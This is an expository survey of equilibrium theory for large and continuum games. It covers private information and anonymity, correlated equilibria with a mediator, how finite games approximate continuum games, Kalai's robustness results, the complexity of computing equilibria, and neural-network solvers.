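### Strategies, and when to judge them

*Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity* (Hellwig, 2022) uses a Fubini extension to build games with private information. First, chance determines θ and gives each player a type, which contains everything the player privately knows. Each player then sees their own type and chooses an action. A strategy is a function from types to actions, such as "enter if the cost is below 1/2". Player i's payoff u_i(θ, t, a, x) depends on θ, the player's own type t and action a, and the distribution x of the others' actions.

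A strategy is optimal before the player learns their type if no other strategy gives a higher expected payoff, and optimal afterwards if the chosen action maximises the expected payoff given that type. Hellwig notes that the two requirements are equivalent, except for types that together have probability zero. For instance, a firm that also entered at costs between 0.6 and 0.7 would lose money at those costs, which would lower its expected profit before it learns its cost.

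A stricter requirement is that no player has regrets after learning everyone's draws. In the entry game without a shock, every equilibrium strategy meets this requirement, because firms already know that x will be 1/2. *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games* (Khan, Rath and colleagues, 2015) studies this property when players randomise independently.

Aggregate risk can cause regret. Suppose again that θ is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, but that each firm sees only its total cost t = c + θ. A firm with t below 0.4 can infer that θ is 0, and a firm with t above 1 can infer that θ is 0.4. All other firms still consider the two values equally likely.

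In the only equilibrium, firms enter if t is below 0.6. The share of entrants is then 0.6 without the shock and 0.2 with it, so a firm with t = 0.6 expects a share of 0.4 and breaks even. When firms knew θ, the shares were 0.5 and 0.3. The shock now lowers the share by 0.4 instead of 0.2, because a firm with a high cost cannot tell whether its competitors have high costs too. Entrants with t between 0.4 and 0.6 lose money if there is no shock, and firms with t between 0.6 and 0.8 stay out when there is one, although they could have made a profit.

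Players may also learn about the common shock over time. In Shmaya and Ziliotto's (2024) *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games*, each player receives a continuous stream of private signals about an unknown quantity that affects everyone's costs. If the quantity initially has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ² per unit of time, the remaining variance at time t is σ²/(σ² + t). With σ = 1, this variance falls to one half at time 1 and one tenth at time 9.

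Players' estimates still differ because their signals differ, but the path of the population is deterministic given the unknown quantity. Shmaya and Ziliotto prove that an equilibrium exists under standard conditions and is unique if players are averse to crowds at every value of that quantity.

### Anonymity in beliefs

Names can matter even if payoffs depend on other firms only through x. Suppose that northern firms enter at costs below 0.6 and southern firms at costs below 0.4. Two firms may expect the same distribution of costs in the whole population but disagree about which region has lower costs. They will then expect different numbers of entrants.

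Hellwig therefore adds a second condition, anonymity in beliefs. Given what a player knows, exchanging almost any two other players must leave the joint probabilities of their types unchanged. If all beliefs come from a common prior, the condition holds for almost every player exactly when the types are exchangeable in the same sense under that prior. A common prior is a single set of probabilities that everybody shares before learning their types.

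A version of Bruno de Finetti's theorem implies that exchangeable types are independent once we know some aggregate variable. In Hellwig's model, this variable can be the distribution of types in the population. A conditional version of the exact law, due to Lei Qiao and colleagues, then implies that each player's conditional probabilities equal that distribution. The separation of aggregate from individual risk, which we assumed in the entry game, thus follows from symmetry between the players. To choose an action, a player needs beliefs only about θ, the distribution of types, and the distribution of strategies.

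Hellwig also asks which beliefs can come from a common prior. Any probabilities for the type distributions can serve as a prior, but a common prior limits how beliefs may vary with a player's own type. Suppose that either 80 percent of firms have low costs or 20 percent do. Having a low cost is four times as likely in the first case, so a low-cost firm's odds on that case are four times the prior odds. A high-cost firm's odds are one quarter of the prior odds. Under any common prior that allows both cases, the low-cost firm's odds must be sixteen times the high-cost firm's. If all firms consider the two cases equally likely regardless of their own cost, their beliefs cannot come from a common prior.

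### Recommendations from a mediator

Players may also receive advice, for example from a navigation app. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), in *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games*, extend the concept to large populations. They work only with the shares of players choosing each action, because describing all the signals that a continuum of named players might receive would bring back the difficulty with independent draws.

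In their model, the mediator knows θ and chooses a population state x at random, with probabilities that may depend on θ. The mediator then recommends each action a to a randomly selected share x_a of the players. If all players have the same payoff function, obeying is an equilibrium when, for every two actions a and b,

E[x_a u(a, x, θ)] ≥ E[x_a u(b, x, θ)].

The weight x_a is needed because a player is more likely to receive the recommendation a when many others receive it too.

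A mediator can make everyone better off. In an example that Koessler and colleagues take from earlier work, staying at home costs 1 and going to a bar costs |4x − 2|, where x is the share of people who go. Going to the bar therefore costs nothing when half the population goes. Without a mediator, x is 0, 1/4 or 3/4 in equilibrium, and the average cost is 1 in each case.

Now suppose that the mediator tells everyone to stay at home with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends a random half of the population to the bar. People sent to the bar know it will be half full, so going costs them nothing. For those told to stay at home, the bar is equally likely to be empty or half full. Going would cost them 1 on average, the same as staying, so they have no reason to disobey. The average cost falls to 2/3.

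Koessler and colleagues prove that this kind of gain is impossible if players know θ and the game has a concave potential, as the road game does. Every correlated equilibrium is then a random choice among ordinary equilibria, all of which give the same payoffs. The entry game with a known θ and finitely many cost levels also has a concave potential, so even a mediator who knew every firm's cost could not change the share of entrants.

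The result fails if only the mediator knows θ. Suppose that road A has an accident half the time, which adds an hour to the trip, while road B always takes 20 minutes longer than A does without an accident. Traffic does not affect travel time on either road. The mediator sends everyone to A if there is no accident. If there is one, the mediator sends everyone to A with probability 1/2 and everyone to B otherwise. Drivers told to take A put the chance of an accident at one third, so they expect a delay of 20 minutes, the same as on B, and are willing to obey. All drivers are therefore sometimes on A during an accident, whereas at most half could be if the shares on each road depended only on whether there was an accident.

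## The same games with finitely many players

These models use a continuum of players to approximate a finite population, in which each player has a little influence and the share of players choosing an action only roughly matches the probability of choosing it. We can measure both approximation errors in an example. Suppose that n people each choose between staying at home (A), which gives a payoff of 1/2, and going to a bar (B), which gives a payoff of 1 minus the share of people who choose B. With a continuum of players, half choose B in equilibrium.

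### One hundred people

Let k be the number of people on B. Nobody on B wants to leave if 1 − k/n is at least 1/2, so k can be at most n/2. A person who moved from A to B would raise the number on B to k + 1, so nobody on A wants to move if 1 − (k + 1)/n is at most 1/2, which requires k to be at least n/2 − 1. The pure equilibria therefore have 49 or 50 people on B when n = 100, and 4,999 or 5,000 when n = 10,000.

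Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, use the same game to describe people deciding whether to stay home or go out during a pandemic. In their version, the payoff from going out depends on the share of the other n − 1 people who go out, and exactly 50 out of 100 people go out in a pure equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium requires particular people to choose B, and somebody may have to select them. If everyone flips a coin instead, the share choosing B has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.05 for 100 people and 0.005 for 10,000, like the share of low-cost firms in the market-entry game. Flipping a coin is an exact equilibrium in Gradwohl and Kalai's version. If the share includes the player's own choice, however, B's expected payoff is 1/(2n) lower than A's, so a player who always chose A instead of flipping would gain 1/(4n), or 0.0025 with 100 people.

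People can regret more than that once the coins have landed. If 57 of the 100 choose B, each of them gets 0.43 but would have got 0.5 by staying home. The typical regret shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many people. The expected gain before the coins land shrinks faster, like 1/n.

### From the continuum to finite games and back

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026), Radner introduced the concept explicitly for static games, with oligopolies in mind, where exact best responses may be unrealistic.

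Carmona (2004), in *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players*, uses a slightly weaker version, in which a fraction ε of the players may gain more than ε. He proves that a pure profile is an equilibrium of a continuum game exactly when we can select larger and larger finite groups of its players such that

- the joint distribution of payoff functions and actions in the groups converges to that of the whole population,
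- the profile, restricted to each group, is an approximate equilibrium of the game among its members, with an error that goes to zero.

If there are finitely many actions, or if the payoffs are equicontinuous, the error bound can hold for every player in the group.

Carmona's example is the game with two meeting places, where a player's payoff is the share of people at the place they choose. If the number of players N is even and they split evenly, each gets 1/2. A player who moved would get 1/2 + 1/N, because they would add one person to the other place. The even split is therefore a 1/N-equilibrium for every even N, but not an exact equilibrium. The only exact pure equilibria are those in which everyone goes to the same place.

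In the other direction, Chen, Wu and Xu (2020) prove in *A Unifying Closed Graph Property for Equilibria in Large Games* that if finite games converge to a continuum game and the average states of their equilibria also converge, the limit of those states is the state of an equilibrium of the continuum game. That equilibrium may be mixed. For example, in the game where player i wants to choose i or −i, the finite versions have pure equilibria, but on the unit interval only a mixed profile produces the limit of their average states.

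Carmona (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, shows that if payoffs come from an equicontinuous family, all sufficiently large finite games have approximate equilibria that are nearly pure. He also proves that this statement is equivalent to Mas-Colell's existence theorem.

### When exact pure equilibria exist

A finite game may have no exact pure equilibrium, however many players it has. In an example from Carmona and Podczeck, the number of players n is even and at least four, and only actions 0 and 1 are worth choosing. Action 1 always gives a payoff of 1. If a share e of the other players choose 1, action 0 gives a payoff of 3/2 − e to half of the players, the conformists, and 1/2 + e to the other half, the contrarians. Conformists therefore want to do what most others do, and contrarians want to do the opposite.

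Suppose two conformists choose differently in an equilibrium. The one on 0 must see mostly 0s among the others, and the one on 1 must see mostly 1s. But the player on 0 sees one more 1 than the other does, so this is impossible. All conformists therefore choose the same action, say 0. Each contrarian then sees a majority on 0 and chooses 1. Each conformist now sees n/2 players on 1 and only n/2 − 1 on 0, so the conformists would rather switch.

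The failure is small in terms of payoffs. If half of each group chooses each action, nobody can gain more than 1/(2(n − 1)) by switching actions, or about 0.005 with 100 players.

Carmona and Podczeck prove that such games are exceptional. In their model, actions vary continuously, payoffs are twice continuously differentiable and depend on the other players through finitely many averages, and best replies never lie on the boundary of the action set. The continuum games of this kind have an open dense subset such that finite games converging to any game in the subset have a strict pure equilibrium once they are large enough. In a strict equilibrium, every player has only one best action.

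To see why, suppose that only the average action e matters, and let R(e) be the average of everyone's best replies to e. An equilibrium of the continuum game solves R(e) = e. Each game in the open dense subset has an equilibrium near which every player has a single best reply that changes smoothly with e, and where the slope of R is not 1. The graph of R therefore crosses the diagonal there instead of merely touching it. In a large finite game, the players face slightly different averages, but this disturbance is too small to remove the crossing.

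Carmona and Podczeck obtain similar results for finite action sets in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria of large finite-player games*. Their *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibrium in large finite-player games* (2022) also treats action sets that are manifolds, such as a circle.

They also show that every equilibrium distribution of every continuum game in their model, including those outside the dense subset, is a limit of strict pure equilibria of finite games, whose payoffs may be slightly different. For example, we can make the even split between the meeting places strict by giving each of the N people an attachment worth 2/N to the place where they are. Staying then gives a payoff of 1/2 + 2/N, and moving gives 1/2 + 1/N. As N grows, the attachments shrink to zero and the payoffs approach those of the original game.

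### Using the continuum's rule in a finite crowd

These theorems don't show how finitely many players could find their equilibrium. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, propose that each player do what a player with the same payoff function does in a symmetric equilibrium of the continuum game. They allow mixed strategies, so players with the same payoff function use the same probabilities but may take different actions.

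Suppose the travel time on road a is twice the fraction of drivers who use it, and the travel time on road b equals the fraction who use it. With a continuum of drivers, one third use a in equilibrium, and both roads take 2/3. If there are n drivers and each chooses a with probability 1/3, the expected time is (2n + 4)/(3n) for a driver on a and (2n + 1)/(3n) for a driver on b. With 100 drivers, these times are 0.68 and 0.67. A driver who always took b instead of randomising would save 1/(3n) on average, which is 1/300 with 100 drivers.

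When payoff functions differ, the players need a rule that assigns a strategy to each payoff function. Chen and colleagues prove that if the rule is continuous at almost every payoff function in the continuum game, it gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite games. The error goes to zero as the finite games converge to the continuum game. With probability approaching one, the actions the players end up taking also form an approximate pure equilibrium. The proof assumes that every payoff function in the finite games also occurs in the continuum game, or is a limit of ones that do. If there are only finitely many payoff functions, the continuity condition always holds.

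Without continuity, the rule can fail completely. In their counterexample, each player i in the unit interval chooses 0 or 1 and receives

i + (a − x₁)²,

where x₁ is the share choosing 1. Everyone wants to be in the minority, and the term i only gives each player a different payoff function. Suppose the rule tells player i to choose 1 if i is a rational number, and otherwise to choose 1 with probability 1 − i. The rational numbers have length zero, so x₁ is 1/2 and the rule gives an equilibrium of the continuum game.

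Take the finite game with players 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. All are rational, so the rule sends everyone to 1. A single player who switched to 0 would gain (1 − 1/n)², which approaches 1 as n grows. The rational players form a group of size zero in the continuum, so ignoring them does no harm there, but they are the only players in the finite game. A continuous rule for the same game, such as telling everyone to flip a coin, works well.

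### After learning what others did

Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, proves that in every equilibrium of many large games, players would have little reason to change their choices even if they could watch others, talk to them or revise their decisions.

The theorem covers games in which

- there are finitely many possible types and actions,
- players' types are independent,
- payoffs depend on the others only through the shares of players with each type and action,
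- payoffs are equicontinuous, with the same bound for games of every size.

For every ε > 0, the probability that some player could gain more than ε after seeing everyone's type and action then falls exponentially with the number of players. In the A/B game with coin flips, the probability that some player could gain more than 0.1 is about 3 percent with 100 players and below 10⁻⁸⁰ with 10,000.

This also gives another kind of purification. Kalai (2006) points out in *Structural Robustness of Large Games* that Schmeidler's theorem requires us to construct a pure equilibrium, whereas in a large finite game, players almost always produce an approximate pure equilibrium simply by playing a mixed one.

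The result extends to other changes in the rules, such as letting people choose one after another. In Kalai's main example, each person is equally likely to prefer computer I or M. A person gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of others who made the same choice. When everyone chooses at the same time, it is an equilibrium for each person to choose their favourite. When two players choose in turn, the second does better by copying the first. With 10,000 players, someone who sees the first ten choose M still expects the thousands after them to divide about evenly. Someone choosing near the end has seen almost everyone's choice, but by then the shares are very likely close to one half.

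Partial information needs a separate argument because it can cause regret more often than full information does. Kalai gives the example of a parent who doesn't insure a child's car. Accidents are rare, so full information seldom leads to regret, but the parent may regret the decision every time the child is late coming home. Kalai (2002), in a draft of *Large Robust Games*, bounds the probability of such regret. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and full information reveals a gain above ε with probability at most ρ. If some partial information gives a player an expected gain above ε + ζ, then, given that information, the probability that full information would reveal a gain above ε must exceed ζ, because the gain is at most 1 in that case and at most ε otherwise. The player therefore receives such partial information with probability at most ρ/ζ. For n players together, the bound is nρ/ζ,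 which still goes to zero as n grows because ρ falls exponentially.

The strategies remain an approximate Nash equilibrium under the new rules, but they may stop being sensible after some deviations. Suppose a million women choose between computers M and I, and a million men choose after them. Everyone wants to match the others, but women prefer to match on M and men on I. If we reason backwards from the last man, everyone chooses M. Everyone choosing I is also an equilibrium, and at least a million people would have to deviate from it before anyone's planned choice of I stopped being best.

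Continuity rules out games in which one player can greatly affect everyone's payoffs. In Kalai's counterexample, one expert knows which computer is better, and all the others choose by flipping a coin. About half of the others want to switch once they see the expert's choice, however many players there are. The expert is only 1/n of the population, but a change in the expert's type switches everyone's payoffs between 0 and 1.

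Independence also matters, as an example from Gradwohl and Kalai shows. A television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person is a viewer with probability 2/3. Viewers know the quality and stay at home only if the programme is good. The others don't know the quality and face the A/B game. In a symmetric equilibrium they flip a coin, so about 1/6 of the population goes out if the programme is good and 5/6 if it is bad. Going out then gives a payoff of 5/6 or 1/6, respectively, compared with 1/2 for staying at home. Half of the people who flipped a coin regret the result by 1/3. Adding players doesn't reduce this regret, because all players face the same aggregate risk, as in the market-entry game.

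Large games can also be robust to people who behave unexpectedly. Suppose that 20 of the other 99 people insist on B while everyone else flips a coin. In Gradwohl and Kalai's version, B's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.4. In a crowd of 10,000, about 2,000 people would have to insist on B to have the same effect. More generally, Gradwohl and Kalai report that if no player has much influence on another's payoff, every equilibrium remains approximately optimal even when a fixed fraction of the players behave arbitrarily.

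### Equilibria that depend on having no influence

Some continuum equilibria are far from any equilibrium of the same game with finitely many players. *Strategic behavior in non-atomic games* (Barlo and Carmona, 2011) gives a voting example in which each party's share of the seats equals its share of the votes, and voters care only about who gets the seats.

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer party L and the rest prefer party R. Each voter's payoff is their favourite party's share of the seats. With a continuum of voters, no single vote changes the seats, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everyone votes for the party they dislike and R gets 60 percent of the seats. With 100 voters, an L supporter who switched from R to L in that profile would raise L's share from 40 to 41 percent. Everyone gains by voting for their favourite, whatever the others do, so L gets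 60 percent in the only equilibrium. The same is true with 100 million voters, although each vote then changes a party's share by only one part in 100 million.

Barlo and Carmona propose a refinement, strategic equilibrium, that restores this small incentive within the continuum. They let each player believe that their own choice has weight ε and that everyone else's choices together have weight 1 − ε. If L has 40 percent of the votes, an L supporter expects L to get 0.4(1 − ε) + ε of the seats after voting for L, and 0.4(1 − ε) after voting for R. All voters therefore choose their favourite for every positive ε. A strategic equilibrium is a limit of equilibria under such beliefs as ε goes to zero, and honest voting is the only one in this example.

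Barlo and Carmona prove that strategic equilibria exist under standard assumptions and that all of them are Nash equilibria of the continuum game. Each player believes that they alone have influence, so the players' beliefs are inconsistent with each other. The advantage of this concept is that we never have to solve the finite games.

Carmona's limit equilibrium keeps only the limits of exact equilibria of the finite games. The two refinements can select different equilibria. The even split between the meeting places is a strategic equilibrium, since each person believes that their presence would add ε to either place and is therefore indifferent. But it is not a limit equilibrium if we consider only pure equilibria of the finite games.

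These refinements are compatible with Carmona and Podczeck's result that continuum equilibria are limits of equilibria of finite games, because Carmona and Podczeck allow small changes in payoffs. If each of n voters received 2/n for voting against their favourite party, each would lose 1/n in seats but gain overall, so the perverse outcome would be a strict equilibrium. The payment shrinks to zero as n grows.

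So whether we should discard an equilibrium depends on what else affects the players. The refinement is convincing if we know that voters care only about seats. But in a large electorate, the weather or the queue at the polling station may matter more to a voter than one vote's effect on the seats, and a refinement based on that effect alone could select the wrong equilibrium.

### Why different payoffs make equilibria hard to compute

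The A/B game still has a pure equilibrium when people have different payoffs, if person i simply gets h_i from staying at home. We can find one by ranking people by h_i and sending them out, starting with the lowest, until the next person would do better at home.

The problem becomes harder if each player's payoff can depend in any way on how many others choose each action. With two actions, a player's payoffs form a table with 2n entries, one for each action and each number of others who choose B. If all players have the same table, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose B with the same probability, so there is only one unknown. If the tables differ, there may be n unknown probabilities, and each player's incentives can depend on all the others' probabilities.

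For any fixed number of actions and any fixed error, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou found algorithms that compute an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the game. Yu Cheng, Ilias Diakonikolas and Alistair Stewart later reduced the error to n^(−1+α) for any fixed α > 0, where n is the number of players, so the error can shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

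Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, proves a lower bound for games with three actions and an error of 1/n. If a basic search problem, finding another end of a path in a huge graph, takes exponential time, then any deterministic algorithm needs more than polynomial time, namely n^p, where the exponent p grows almost as fast as log n. The best known algorithms for this error take quasipolynomial time, meaning that their exponent grows no faster than some power of log n.

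The hardness arises because a player's expected payoff in an anonymous game can depend on the opponents' individual probabilities, not only on their average. Suppose a player receives 1 if both of two opponents choose B, and 0 otherwise. If the opponents choose B independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected payoff is p₁p₂. This is 1/4 when both probabilities are 1/2 and 0 when they are 1 and 0, although the expected number of opponents choosing B is one in both cases.

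Liu uses this to turn equations into games. Liu represents each unknown as a small adjustment to one player's probabilities, and designs other players' payoff tables to pick out that adjustment from the distribution of the counts. Each player gets a different reference point so that the players can be told apart. With three actions, a mixed strategy has two free probabilities, so the reference points can form a grid. Picking out a row and a column takes less extreme payoffs than picking out one point among many on a line, so the hardness result holds for errors up to 1/n.

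Liu shows that, even with two actions, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete at a much higher precision, with an error of 2^(−n^c) for any fixed rational c > 0. The class PPAD also contains the problem of finding approximate equilibria in general games. The hard games resemble the A/B game. One action always gives a payoff of 1/2, and for all but at most two players, the payoff from the other action is constant except at no more than five counts. With three actions, exact equilibria are as hard to compute as those of general games. Exact equilibria may involve irrational probabilities, even with three players and two actions.

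These results don't conflict with Kalai's theorem, because in Liu's tables one more person choosing an action can change its payoff sharply. In the A/B game, one person changes the payoff by only 1/n, and the continuum equilibrium already gives an error of 1/(4n).

### Learning a strategy for every player

Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, compute equilibria of games with infinitely many players without replacing them by finite games. They train a neural network that takes a player, such as a point in the unit interval, as input and outputs that player's strategy. Training moves each player's strategy in the direction that raises that player's own payoff, as if the others' strategies were fixed. Because all players share one network, what it learns about some of them carries over to the rest.

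When payoffs jump, as they do in an auction when a bid becomes the highest, the method estimates the direction by adding random noise to the strategies and observing the payoffs. For mixed strategies, the network receives a random number as a second input. Martin and Sandholm measure the remaining error by the average amount players could still gain by switching, which is zero in Mas-Colell's equilibrium distributions. In their tests, the networks converged to approximate equilibria.

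The shared network helps most when similar players should behave similarly, as in the tunnel game, where it has to learn only one cutoff. In the game with left and right, players with almost the same payoff function must divide evenly between the two sides. A smooth function of the player's position can approximate this only by switching back and forth rapidly, but a network with a random input can let each player mix.
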